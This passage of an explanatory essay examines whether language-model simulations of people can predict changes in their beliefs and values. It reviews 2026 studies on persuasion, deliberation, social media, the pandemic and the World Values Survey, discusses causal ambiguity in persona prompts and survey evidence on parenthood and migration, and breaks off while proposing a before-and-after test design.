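To test whether a simulation can predict a change, such as Ines giving up the extra shifts if her father recovered, researchers need people's answers from before and after an experience. Four studies from 2026 use such data, for experiences ranging from reading three online comments to living through six years of national history.

A simulation of change has to be more accurate than a forecast that nobody changes. Suppose 100 people rate a statement on a five-point scale, read an article and rate it again. Sixty keep their answer, 30 move by one point and 10 move by two. The no-change forecast would be off by an average of 0.5 points. A simulation that was given the first ratings and predicted the second with an average error of 0.6 points would look fairly accurate, but it would be worse than that forecast. None of the four papers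 reports this comparison, although it can be calculated from the published figures for one of them.

### Three comments from strangers

The closest match between real and simulated people comes from *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 391 people in the UK how much they agreed that everyone should receive a universal basic income, that penalty shootouts are a good way to decide football matches, and that drugs like Ozempic are a good way to lose weight. For each topic, a randomly chosen half saw the opposite statement instead. Participants rated their agreement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and rated their agreement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

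The model simulated each participant. It received the person's first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographic facts, results on a short personality test and the same three comments, then predicted the person's second answer.

| Model | Average error (points) | Human average minus simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
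| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Only Llama leaned in one direction by more than chance would explain. However, a small lean in the last column does not imply a small error. GPT-5-Mini had the second-largest error but the smallest lean, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

A forecast of no change would have had an error equal to the average size of the human changes. Pohl and colleagues plot that average but don't give it as a number, so the paper doesn't show whether any of the models beat the no-change forecast. (They have released the data, so other researchers could calculate the average.) There is some reason to doubt that any did, because people kept their first answer much more often than the models predicted. Whenever a model predicted a change for someone who kept their answer, it made an error that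 the no-change forecast would have avoided.

When people changed their minds, they tended to move further than the models predicted. The simulated changes were frequent but small, mostly a single point. The changes may have been frequent because a model trained to follow instructions tends to do something when a prompt mentions that it may, though the researchers did not test this. They cite a similar result from Rieger and Roesler, whose simulated advice-takers moved towards the advice far more readily than people did and rarely kept their first judgement.

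The models also failed to predict which comments a participant would find convincing. For each pair of comments, a model could put the two in the same order as the participant or in the opposite order. With three comments there are three pairs, and the measure of agreement is:

Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 3

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed ones, and 0 is the average for unrelated rankings. The six models averaged between −0.04 and 0.02. Participants disagreed a good deal about which comments were best, but each model favoured much the same comments whichever participant it was simulating. The participants ranked the comments only once, so some of their disagreement may be noise. Even so, a model that predicts the same argument will persuade everyone cannot show why it would persuade one person and not another.

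Adding a persona made no consistent difference. When the researchers removed the demographic facts, the personality scores or both in three models, the simulations got slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others. This is probably because, apart from one category of employment, none of these traits had a noticeable association with how far real people changed their views. But agreeableness predicted the changes simulated by Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, and ethnicity and qualifications predicted those simulated by GPT-5.2.

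The wording of the statement affected some models too. Simulated people run on Gemini lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points on average after seeing the statement in favour of it, but by only 0.05 after seeing the statement against. The real participants lowered theirs by a similar amount in both cases, 0.43 after the statement in favour and 0.36 after the statement against.

The participant's real first answer helped the models most. When they had to guess it from the rest of the persona, all six produced too few strong opinions and then made systematic errors when predicting the second answers from those guesses.

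The study measured a short, mild change. The researchers deliberately avoided topics so close to people's identity that nobody would change their mind. Every participant read comments, so the study can't separate persuasion from the normal variation in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. The comments were public and may have been in the models' training text, which would, if anything, have made the simulations look better than they are.

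### Three days of argument about two reactors

A deliberative poll gives citizens more time. Organisers survey a panel, provide information from both sides, let the members discuss it and survey them again. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce it. (The study by Jang, Kim and Lee on why simulated answers lose variety is a separate paper.)

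The 498 simulated citizens were built from real records of the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. Each persona contained only age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds, each speaking once per round.

The table gives the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side. The last two columns show variations on the debate.

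| | First survey | After information | After debate | After sealed monologue | After debate, with real first answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% | 43.2% |
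| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.8% |

In five of the six models, the simulated people's initial views differed clearly from the real panel's. Reading the summaries lowered support for resuming construction in five models, whereas the panel's support rose slightly. After the debate, a majority in every model wanted to halt construction, but the real panel recommended resuming it.

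A no-change forecast, that the panel's result would stay at its initial 57.0%, would have missed the final result by 2.2 points. The simulated debates missed it by 10 to 29 points. This comparison is a little unfair to the simulations, because most of the simulated citizens were not given the panel's first answers. Models given those answers still missed by 5 to 16 points.

Counting only the people who chose a side leaves out the largest change, though. The undecided fell from 35.8% of the panel at the first survey to 3.3% by the end. A forecast of no change in all three options would therefore have a total variation distance of about 0.33 from the final result. In a version of the survey that allowed "undecided", the models' distances after the debate were between 0.13 and 0.29. They all beat the no-change forecast, mostly by leaving few people undecided. But they did much worse than a simple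 guess that every undecided person would choose a side in the same proportions as those who already had, which would have had a distance of about 0.04.

The models' knowledge of the outcome doesn't explain their errors. All six correctly named the side that had won in 2017 when asked directly, without a persona. But when the researchers gave the plant an invented name, no model's answers came more than two points closer to the panel's, and three models' answers moved further away.

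### The sealed monologue

The simulated debates looked like real ones. Speakers gave reasons, replied to one another and often changed sides. To find out whether the replies caused the changes, Jang and colleagues reran the same simulated citizens in a "sealed monologue". Each citizen still spoke three times and answered the survey after every round, but the discussion record in its prompt contained only its own earlier turns, not those of the other five.

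The groups reached nearly the same results whether or not their members could read what the others had said. On the reactors, the final results differed by at most nine points. The researchers had also run the control on questions from two Korean surveys about the environment and the low birth rate, with groups that began split three against three. With five of the six models, the average final count differed by less than half a person per group. With GPT-6-sol, an average of 5.70 out of six members ended up favouring environmental protection over economic growth in both conditions.

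Hearing the others did have some effect. Individual groups differed more between the debate and the monologue than between two runs of the monologue, and with GPT-6-sol the extra difference was about a third of a person. Most of it came from the question on which the simulated citizens had been most evenly divided. On nearly all the questions, groups ended with similar views whether they had started evenly split or unanimous on either side, and they usually ended on the side that most of the personas had chosen in the survey. The model seems to have returned to its own usual answer as it wrote.

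Another experiment gave every simulated citizen an argument against its current position and varied only the label showing who was speaking. With GPT-6-sol, 18% switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, 75% when it had no label, and 93% when it was labelled as the simulated citizen's own last turn. The order varied a little between models, but in all six the "own turn" label was at or near the top, and attributing the argument to another participant switched fewer simulated citizens than using no label.

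The real panel had no matching control, so nobody knows how far its members would have moved after three days alone with the reading material. The simulated debate was also much simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations, moderators and time for questions. The organisers published individual records only from the first survey, so the comparison is between group totals. The panel's total stayed at 59%, but many members could have switched sides in both directions.

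Two other language models scored the debates and the control's sealed monologues for the quality of reasoning and respect. The monologues scored at least as well as the debates, as did groups in which nobody had changed sides. So if a simulated Ines discussed motherhood with a simulated friend and came away with new priorities, a moving and well-argued transcript would not show that the friend had influenced the change.

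### Drifting and freezing

Long simulations add another difficulty, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next. Pohl and colleagues call this risk simulation drift. Their models did passably when they started from a person's real view but failed when they started from one they had generated. In a simulation with several rounds, every round after the first starts from a generated view.

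Suppose a model moves a simulated person a tenth of the way towards neutral at every step. Someone who starts at "strongly agree", or 2 on the scale, would be at 1.8 after one step, a change few researchers would notice. After 21 steps, they would be at about 0.2 and have almost no opinion. This assumes the error always points the same way. Pohl and colleagues tested a single step, so they showed why drift is likely but did not measure how fast it happens.

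In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2026), Composta, Fontana and colleagues placed 100 simulated Italians on an imitation of Twitter for 21 simulated days, a common length for such simulations. They took the users' political leanings and activity levels from real tweets about the 2022 election. At the end of each day, the language model updated the opinions of that day's active users and wrote a short justification for each opinion, and both went into later prompts.

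The simulated opinions changed much as they do in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula in which a person's new opinion is a weighted mix of other people's opinions and their own original one. Changing the language model, the starting network or the way the site recommended posts made no significant difference. Agreement with the formula doesn't show that the simulated users changed their views as Italian voters did. Composta and colleagues conclude that such simulations need a more careful model of how people think.

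In the formula, a person's original opinion influences every later one, and a chain of prompts can lose that influence. An obvious remedy is to keep reminding the model of the original opinion. Jang and colleagues tried a mild version of this in the debates on environmental and family policy, by adding a line to the first speaking prompt that gave the simulated citizen's own survey answer. With the line, between 0% and 15% of simulated citizens changed sides over three rounds, depending on the model, compared with between 40% and 49% without it. The 0% result was for GPT-6-sol.

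The effect seems to work through the simulated citizen's own words. When the researchers hid a speaker's earlier turns from the prompt for the final survey, much of the movement returned. They can't say whether the model was imitating human consistency, being swayed by its own repetition, or treating the line as an instruction.

In a simulation of Ines over ten years, her present views may give way to the model's usual answer if the prompt doesn't repeat them, but may never change if it does. How much she changes would then depend largely on whether the researcher chose to repeat those views in the prompt.

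### Ten months of a pandemic

Zhang and Ma's twins, built from pandemic survey data, can be used to study slower change. The survey, COVID-Dynamic, questioned Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021, starting with 1,797 people. The period included lockdowns, the protests after the killing of George Floyd and a presidential election. If the twins could track how people changed through these events, giving them the date of each survey should make their answers more accurate.

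Changing the date and context in the prompt hardly affected the results. The most detailed test used 12 versions of the prompt for the tenth round, from August 2020. The versions gave the correct date, a past or future date, or no date. Some included a summary of deaths, unemployment and restrictions at the time, and some replaced COVID-19 with an invented "BEIGUO pandemic". Only gpt-oss-120b did noticeably worse with the invented pandemic and a past date, while the other three models stayed at 0.77 to 0.79 throughout. A second test, covering all 16 rounds, also found no consistent benefit from including the date or the summary.

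Before each twin answered the survey, the researchers had it name the main event of the time, to check that the models had registered the information. When given only the date of the November round, all 860 twins mentioned the presidential election. In the seventh round, all 1,151 mentioned the George Floyd protests.

Zhang and Ma also had twins fill in a personality questionnaire from the November round, and dates and events made no clear difference there either. This is a good result for personality, which isn't supposed to change from week to week, but finding no clear difference is more worrying for opinions about a pandemic.

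Each persona contained the participant's demographic facts from the first round and many of the answers the person gave in the same round as the questions to be predicted. A twin for August therefore already had Ines's August level of worry, or something close to it, which left little for the date to add. The result would be even more worrying if the twins had started from old information. The experiment shows that dates and news add little to a fresh set of answers, but it doesn't test whether a twin built in April could have worked out what the person would say in August.

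Zhang and Ma also don't report how well a no-change forecast would have done. They compared the twins with random answers, not with each participant's own answer from the previous round. An accuracy of 0.77 would be impressive if participants had often changed their answers during the year, but poor if most had repeated them. A stronger test would give the twin only the April answers and an account of the following months, then compare its August answers with the person's real August answers and with their April answers. Zhang and Ma recommend using models whose training text ends before the period they have to predict.

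### Six years between surveys

The most favourable result concerns change in whole groups. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses three rounds of the World Values Survey from China (2007, 2012 and 2018) and the United States (2006, 2011 and 2017). The survey asks about the importance of family, religion, trust in others and whether men make better political leaders, and these questions are closer to values than questions about Ozempic are.

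The researchers grouped respondents by sex, age, education and income. This gave 28 groups in China and 23 in the United States that they considered large enough. One was middle-aged American women with higher education and a medium income. For each group and question, the model had to predict the most common answer in the last round.

The method has two steps. In the first, which the researchers call value trajectory prediction, fine-tuning trains the model on how a group's answers changed between the first two rounds. The prompt describes the group and gives the year, the question and the group's previous answer. In the second step, the model receives the group's answer from the second round and predicts its answer in the third.

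For the second step, Pi and colleagues collected 595 American and 1,107 Chinese events from the years between the surveys. They assigned each survey question to one of ten themes, such as security or religious values, and used a program that turns text into lists of numbers to find the three events closest in meaning to that theme. A language model then wrote a short analysis of how those events might have shifted the group's answer, and they added this analysis to the prompt too.

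These results are for the model that scored highest in each country with the full method, on questions asked in all three rounds. The score counts exact matches on multiple-choice questions and gives partial credit for near misses on ten-point scales.

| What the model received | China (Qwen3-14B) | United States (GLM4-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the group only | 59.8 | 54.1 |
| Previous answer, with fine-tuning | 71.2 | 76.1 |
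| Previous answer and events, with fine-tuning | 81.8 | 80.2 |

The method also worked on questions that were missing from the first round and that the model had not seen in training. GLM4-9B scored 86.8 on these in China and 77.3 in the United States.

These gains are large, but they are measured against a model that doesn't have the previous answer. The paper doesn't report how well simply copying that answer would score. If the most common answer stayed the same in 80% of cases, a model could score about 80 by copying it, without predicting a single change. Pi and colleagues suggest that results on new questions in China may have been good because some values were fairly stable between rounds, which makes a comparison with copying more important. However, they plot predicted and observed changes for each group and report that American groups and younger groups changed more, which is some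 evidence that the model did more than copy.

In tests without fine-tuning, adding relevant events usually improved the score, but adding three events chosen at random lowered it. With the previous answer and no events, the models scored 67.3 in China and 58.0 in the United States. With the random events, the same models scored 49.6 and 43.9. The choice of events clearly matters, but unrelated news shouldn't make a group's previous answer less informative. A drop this large suggests that such news easily moves the models' predictions away from that answer.

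The explanations are also hard to check. In one case study, the method identified the World Economic Forum as the event with the strongest influence on American economic values. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations and may miss the real causes. The forecasts are also retrospective. The models appeared years after the last surveys and may have learned about the period from their training text.

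Using the most common answer as the target can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. If the share of a group calling family "very important" fell from 90% to 55%, the target would stay the same. If it fell from 51% to 49%, the target could change. Some groups were also tiny. The group of middle-aged American men with a medium education and a high income had nine, eight and nine respondents in the first three rounds, so one man's answer could determine the group's most common answer.

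The nine men weren't the same people each time either, because the World Values Survey questions new people in each round. A group's answer can change because its members changed their minds, because young people replaced older ones, or because a different handful of people responded. So a forecast for the group can be right without describing a change in any individual.

### Why a life event is a different kind of change

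The studies also differ in how much of what could change a person's views fits into a prompt. Three Reddit comments fit completely, so the model and the participant were given the same text. Much of a three-day deliberation could also be put into a prompt, since it consists largely of talk and reading, but the simulated citizens received only a small part of it.

A pandemic doesn't fit into a prompt in the same way. The prompt can give the date and the death toll, but the months after April 2020 differed from person to person. One participant lost a job, another worked from home in comfort and a third couldn't visit a dying parent. Two people who gave identical answers in April might have given different ones in August for reasons that no summary of the news would include. Over six years, changes in a national survey's results reflect thousands of such histories, as well as the arrival of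 new respondents.

Reading a comment and having a child also change different things about a person. A comment about basic income mostly offers facts and arguments. Ines might read that a drug has a side effect she hadn't heard of and think less of the drug, while caring about health as much as before. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who only needs to learn which box holds the diamond. Having a child may also correct some of her beliefs, but for years it would change her sleep, her income, the people she sees and what she has to do every morning. If Paul is right, she would also learn something from it that she couldn't learn from any comment.

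None of the four studies tests a change of that kind. Some people in the pandemic survey presumably had a child, lost a partner or moved country during those ten months, but Zhang and Ma did not analyze them separately. We can't assume the studies' results apply to life events, whose effects might be easier to predict in one respect. Three comments have a small effect that may be hard to tell from noise, whereas a birth could shift many parents' values a long way in the same direction.

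To simulate becoming a mother, a researcher would probably begin by adding a sentence to the persona, such as "Ines had a daughter in March". That sentence is more like a date than a Reddit comment, because it identifies the cause of a change without describing it in full. Naming the cause changed almost nothing in the pandemic study, while in the Reddit study, where the model could read the cause in full, the simulated people changed their minds too often. Neither result shows which of these errors a simulated mother would make.

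## Can a simulation tell what an unlived experience would do to one person's values?

Suppose a researcher asks Ines's twin how strongly it agrees, from 0 to 10, that family should come before work, and gets a 6. The researcher then adds "Ines had a daughter in March" to the persona, asks again and gets an 8. The two-point difference would be the effect of motherhood on Ines only if both predictions were right, and Ines can confirm only one of them.

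### Two answers, of which Ines can give one

The individual effect of motherhood on Ines can be written as a difference:

individual effect = Y(with) − Y(without)

Y(with) is the answer Ines would give at 37 if she had a child at 35, and Y(without) is the answer she would give at 37 if she did not. A twin supplies both answers, which is what makes the method attractive, but it computes a difference between two predictions:

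simulated effect = twin's answer with the sentence − twin's answer without it

Ines would probably change a little even without a daughter, so her answer today is not the same as Y(without). Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch adults from 2008 to 2020. Over those years, the youngest generation came to value excitement and novelty less and security more. If Ines cares less about excitement at 37 than she does now, her daughter may not be the cause.

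Comparing mothers with childless women would give only an average effect. Suppose 100 women have a first child, and 60 of them move up one point on the family question while 40 move down one point. The average effect is +0.2 (0.6 − 0.4), although every woman moved a full point. A simulation in which 20 women moved up a point and 80 stayed where they were would match the average exactly and be wrong about at least 80 of the women.

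New fathers may be a real example of this. According to PsyPost's *Parenthood linked to shifts in gender ideology, study finds*, husbands who earned a very large share of household income were especially likely to become more traditional about gender roles after a birth, while those who earned a smaller share were more inclined to become more egalitarian. These changes would partly cancel out in an average over all the fathers.

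### What else one added sentence changes

Changing one fact in a persona can change others. For example, if a researcher changes the persona's age to 65, the model may also assume the person is retired. Gui and Toubia (2023) explain in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that a human participant's past is fixed before the experiment begins, while a simulated participant has only the past that the model infers from the prompt. Changing the prompt can therefore change that past.

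Gui and Toubia demonstrated this with 40 supermarket products, which they priced from zero to twice the usual price. They asked GPT-4o-mini to play a shopper and fill in what it had paid for the product last time. The higher the current price, the higher the past price the model gave, although a price the researchers had just invented could not affect what a shopper had already paid. The price it gave for the competing brand rose as well. As the product's price increased, the simulated shoppers' willingness to buy first rose and then fell, while in a survey of about 1,000 Americans it fell steadily.

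The trouble is that the prompt can express two different questions. One asks what a shopper would do if somebody set the price to $5. The other asks what shoppers do in places where the price happens to be $5, which may be expensive shops with expensive alternatives. In the notation of causal inference, where Y is the purchase:

set to $5: P(Y | do(price = 5))

happens to be $5: P(Y | price = 5)

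Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it produces the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers. Even a very good model can't answer both correctly from that prompt. They think a model will tend to answer the "happens to be" question, since most of its training text describes the world as it is rather than the results of experiments.

"Ines had a daughter in March" is ambiguous in the same way. The researcher wants to know how having a daughter would change Ines, given the values she has now. The model may instead predict what women with daughters tend to say, and those women already differed from other women before they had children. PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals* describes a study in which, before their first child was born, future mothers already cared less about status than other women did. In *Value Stability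 and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues found the same kind of selection among students. Even 8 to 11 months before their courses began, future psychology students put more weight on helping others and less on power than future business students did.

A twin built from a two-hour interview should have less of this problem than a demographic persona, because the transcript fixes much of Ines's past. It leaves other things open, such as whether she planned the child and whether she has a partner by then. The model also has to allow for changes the birth would cause, such as broken sleep and shorter hours, because these are part of its effect, whereas a lifelong wish for a large family is not.

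Adding detail to the prompt is not a reliable remedy. In Gui and Toubia's tests, adding demographic facts made the simulated shoppers more realistic, but adding the price of a competing drink made them less so. They then bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise. In another test, the researchers increased the number of personal characteristics from 14 to 30 in 12 stages, and the error fell at first and then rose. A detail gets more weight in a prompt than it would have in the person's life, so a persona that lists Ines's childcare, salary and hours might produce answers that depend too heavily on them.

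Gui and Toubia had more success with explaining the experiment to the model. They told it that the price had been drawn at random from a given range and asked it to predict what the customer would do. This reduced the error for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted chance of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on human answers about other kinds of product helped much more, reducing the error to 0.13, or to 0.11 when combined with the explanation.

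A researcher could adapt this by asking the model to consider the same woman, with the same history up to a given date, in two possible futures. Gui and Toubia tested the idea only on prices, which researchers can set at random. Nobody assigns births at random, so there is no matching human experiment to check the improved prompt against.

Even a sentence with no bearing on values may shift the answers. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, put the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about music genres before a values questionnaire. The choice of genre significantly changed an early ChatGPT model's answers on nine of Schwartz's ten values. That model is long out of date and was not simulating anyone in particular, but the result suggests an easy control, which is to add an irrelevant event to the simulation. If "Ines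 bought a sofa in March" also moves her twin's answer by two points, a two-point change after the birth is very little evidence of how the birth would affect her values.

### Effects in the right order but too large

Park and colleagues' interview study offers some evidence on how well twins predict the effect of a change that researchers did control. Their participants took part in five published experiments, on subjects such as how a person's apparent intentions affect the blame they receive, and so did the twins. Park and colleagues measured each effect with Cohen's d:

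d = (average with the treatment − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The effects among people ranged from 0.04 to 0.90. Twins built from demographic facts exaggerated these effects by a median factor of 8.2. An interview reduced that factor to 5.2, and an interview plus survey answers reduced it to 4.9.

Yet the effects for the richest twins had a correlation of 0.92 with the human effects across the five experiments. The two results are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If a simulation made every effect five times too large, the correlation would still be 1. The twins were good at distinguishing treatments with large effects from those with small ones, but bad at estimating the size of the effects.

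Variance compression is part of the explanation. Suppose a treatment raises the average answer by half a point among both people and twins, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the people and 0.5 for the twins. Then d is 0.25 for the people and 1.0 for the twins.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that five experiments are very few, but a larger study found a similar pattern. Gui and Toubia cite Hewitt and colleagues' study of 70 experiments with nationally representative American samples, in which GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects but were systematically too large. They also cite a less favourable result from Toubia and colleagues, whose twins reproduced only about half of the effects in 11 experiments.

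The factor of 4.9 is a median from five brief experiments, so dividing the two points for Ines by it doesn't show that motherhood would move her by 0.4. For a birth, the exaggeration could be larger or smaller, or the simulated change could even be in the wrong direction. In one of the five experiments, the effect among people was too small to distinguish from zero. The demographic twins showed a clear positive effect, the survey-based twins showed a clear negative one, and the interview-based twins showed no clear effect, as with the people.

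These experiments also compare group averages. A simulation could get all five averages right and still be wrong about which participants the treatment affected, as in the example of the 100 mothers.

### Where a model could learn what an experience does

A model can learn what parents are like from its training text, which contains many accounts by people who have had children, emigrated or been seriously ill. These accounts can describe changes that no questionnaire covers. A mother may write that she stopped caring what her colleagues thought of her, or that she began to understand her own parents.

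Most of these accounts come from people who already know how things turned out. *The transition to parenthood for Australian heterosexual couples* reports on couples interviewed more than once. Two themes in the earlier round were "preparing for the worst" and "future as unknowable". Someone telling the story years later may well leave out that uncertainty and make the outcome sound inevitable. People are also likely to remember their past values as closer to their current ones than they were.

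Writers also follow familiar scripts, and a strong one is that parenthood transforms people. The research article *Parental Identity Development Processes as Predictors of Personal Growth* opens with lines from a song about a man who weeps with joy at the news that his life is going to change, and calls parenthood "a defining moment in the human story". A model trained on text like this would probably predict that parenthood would transform Ines, whether or not that was likely.

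Surveys that follow the same people over time don't always agree with the scripts, such as the expectation that having a child makes people worry more about the planet's future. University of Oldenburg's *Does the birth of a child change parents' environmental concerns?* describes a study in which the changes across all parents were small, though greater concern appeared among university-educated parents whose children had reached primary school age. On happiness, *Rational transformative decision-making* cites British data in which women's life satisfaction rose in the year up to the birth. By the time the child was two or more, satisfaction had fallen among both mothers and fathers, and it stayed lower for at least five years. A model might therefore learn different things from what a parent writes in the first month after the birth and what the same parent writes three years later.

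Panel surveys avoid hindsight because they record what people said before they knew what would happen. But the questions are few and fixed, and in most panels people are interviewed only every year or two. A model could use the surveys to estimate how often and how far people change, and the personal accounts to suggest why.

### What surveys have found after births and migration

A British study shows how much the effect of becoming a parent can depend on the person and her circumstances. In *Entry into Parenthood and Gender Role Attitudes*, Grinza, Devicienti and colleagues (2020) used a panel survey that asked people about four statements, including one that earning money is up to the husband while the home and family are up to the wife. Total scores run from 4 (very traditional) to 20 (very egalitarian). The study covered 3,892 people who had no children in 2010–11. When they were next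 surveyed two years later, 227 of the women and 155 of the men had become parents.

The new mothers' average fell from 14.74 to 14.08, while the average for women who remained childless went from 14.88 to 14.90. The difference between the two changes is −0.68. After adjusting for things like marriage and education, Grinza and colleagues estimated the effect at −0.665, about what we would see if two in three new mothers moved one step on one of the four statements. The men's average change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

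The average hides a large difference between the women:

| Women who became mothers | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|
| All | −0.665 |
| Score of 16 or more before the birth | −1.211 |
| Score below 16 before the birth | No clear change |

Among the women who had scored 16 or more, those who used no childcare outside the couple moved 1.3 points further in the traditional direction than those who did. Women who left paid work to look after the child moved 2.6 points further than women who did not. Grinza and colleagues suggest that people adjust their beliefs to fit an arrangement they can't easily change. But a woman whose views had already shifted might also be more willing to give up her job, and interviews two years apart can't always show which came first.

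If the first explanation is right, the effect of motherhood on Ines's attitudes would depend partly on whether a nursery place is available near her home. Researchers could not learn that in advance by interviewing her, however much they learned about her character.

It might depend on her country too. *Does Parenthood Foster Traditionalism?* finds that women in Japan generally become less supportive of traditional gender roles as they have more children, the opposite of the usual finding in Western countries. They also become more accepting of divorce after having a daughter. The paper's explanation is that people in East Asian cultures are better able to tolerate a mismatch between their attitudes and their behaviour, and so feel less need to reconcile them. A model trained mainly on data from American and British parents could get even the direction of the change wrong for a Japanese mother.

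Gender attitudes are narrower than values in Schwartz's sense, and births seem to affect broader outlooks less. Lönnqvist and colleagues found in 2018 that new mothers came to give more weight to conservation values, which include security, conformity and tradition. By contrast, *Stability and change of spirituality following childbirth*, which used a Swiss panel, found no average change in first-time parents' spirituality over three years. First-time mothers became slightly more different from one another, though, which may mean that some grew more spiritual and others less.

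Migration provides the clearest evidence that people change in different ways. The University of Helsinki's *INPRES project* measured the values of 145 people of Finnish descent before they moved from Russia to Finland and again about 19 months later. On average, security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) became more important to them, and power and achievement less so. But when the researchers compared one migrant's whole pattern of change with another's, the two patterns shared only 2% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.14), so one migrant's changes were almost no help in predicting another's.

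Some of that variety must be noise, because a change score contains the chance variation of two measurements. But it is unlikely to be all noise, because the values that rose and fell together within individuals were mostly the ones Schwartz's theory groups together, and random answers would not produce that pattern.

Migration may be unusual in how much of a person's life it changes at once. Bardi and colleagues studied police recruits, students and Poles who had moved to Britain, and found that all three groups already held values that fitted their new setting near the start. Further change towards the new setting occurred mainly among the migrants, whose work, friends, language and home had all changed. A new police officer who values independence can still pursue it outside work. By this reasoning, a first child should change a person's values more than a new job, but perhaps less than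 emigration.

There is less evidence on illness. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists the diagnosis of a serious health problem, along with war, terrorist attacks and military service, among the events after which researchers have found changes in values. To predict how cancer would change someone's priorities, a model would have to rely heavily on patients' own accounts, which come only from people who lived long enough, and felt able, to write them.

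Despite these changes, people's values are fairly stable. In the Dutch study by Leijen and colleagues, the average correlation between people's scores on the same value was 0.53 from one round to the next and 0.44 between the first and last rounds, 12 years apart. If the first figure were entirely due to real change, that change would have accumulated, leaving almost no correlation after 12 years. Since the correlation fell only a little further, much of the difference between any two rounds is probably noise, and the rest is slow change. It is therefore hard to predict Ines's values in three years more accurately than by assuming they will stay roughly the same.

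### Predicting the life as well as the values

If nursery places and working hours affect how a mother's attitudes change, forecasting her values requires forecasting her circumstances too. Some researchers have trained models on the sequence of events in people's lives. The best known, life2vec, was trained on the records of about six million Danes and could predict outcomes such as death better than chance. Most countries have no such records. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a language model with 24 billion weights, which already contains much general knowledge about lives, and fine-tunes it on data from about 65,000 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel.

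Each life is written out in words as a list of dated events, such as leaving school at 18, an apprenticeship, work as a nurse, marriage at 26, two children, and high blood pressure at 52. Liu and colleagues cut each list off at a random point and had the model predict what came next.

| Model | Right about the next event | Right about the event and the age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
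| Best conventional method (XGBoost) | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |

The language model's main advantage was in predicting when events would happen. It was only slightly better than the best conventional method at predicting what would happen next, which suggests that life histories of this kind contain limited information about that. Its accuracy was lower between the ages of 20 and 30, when most people make several of the choices that shape their lives.

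Liu and colleagues also asked for everything that would happen in the rest of the recorded life, on average another 23 years. Of the types of event that appeared in either the predicted life or the real one, about 63% appeared in both. When they named a future event and asked when it would happen, the answer was off by an average of 4.2 years. These are good results for a difficult task. In an older contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, even sophisticated machine learning predicted poorly how people's lives would turn out. But with errors of this size, Ines's life could still go quite differently from the forecast.

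LifeSentence also reproduced known patterns that were not built into it, including mothers' lower incomes and their tendency to move into part-time work after a birth. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to explore what-if questions. For example, a researcher could add a birth at 35 to someone's record and compare the predicted futures with and without it. But the training data came from people who happened to have children at 35, not people who were assigned to have them, so Gui and Toubia's objection applies here too. The predicted futures also cover only jobs, marriages, illnesses and measures such as income and life satisfaction, not what the person would care about.

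Researchers can get around the unpredictability by asking for conditional forecasts, such as what Ines would say as a mother with a nursery place and a job, and what she would say as a mother with neither. The model then doesn't have to predict her circumstances, and the forecasts may be more useful to someone making a decision. But the researcher has to choose which circumstances to describe, out of all those that might matter.

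### Building the twin before the event

The most direct test would be to build twins before an event and score their predictions after it. Researchers would interview women without children, give them a questionnaire about values, and perhaps collect records of choices such as extra shifts. They would then have each twin predict the woman's answers two or three years later, both with a child and without one, and store the predictions. At that point, they would ask the women the same questions.

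The twins would have to beat three forecasts. The first assumes no change. The second is better, and adds the average change that earlier surveys found among new mothers. The third is better still, and uses the average change for similar women, since the British results show that a woman's earlier attitudes make a difference. A twin that can't beat the third forecast adds nothing to what the surveys already show.

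The 100 invented mothers, of whom 60 moved up a point and 40 moved down, show what the twins would have to achieve:

| Forecast | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 |
| Average change (+0.2 for everyone) | 0.96 |
| Most common change (+1 for everyone) | 0.80 |
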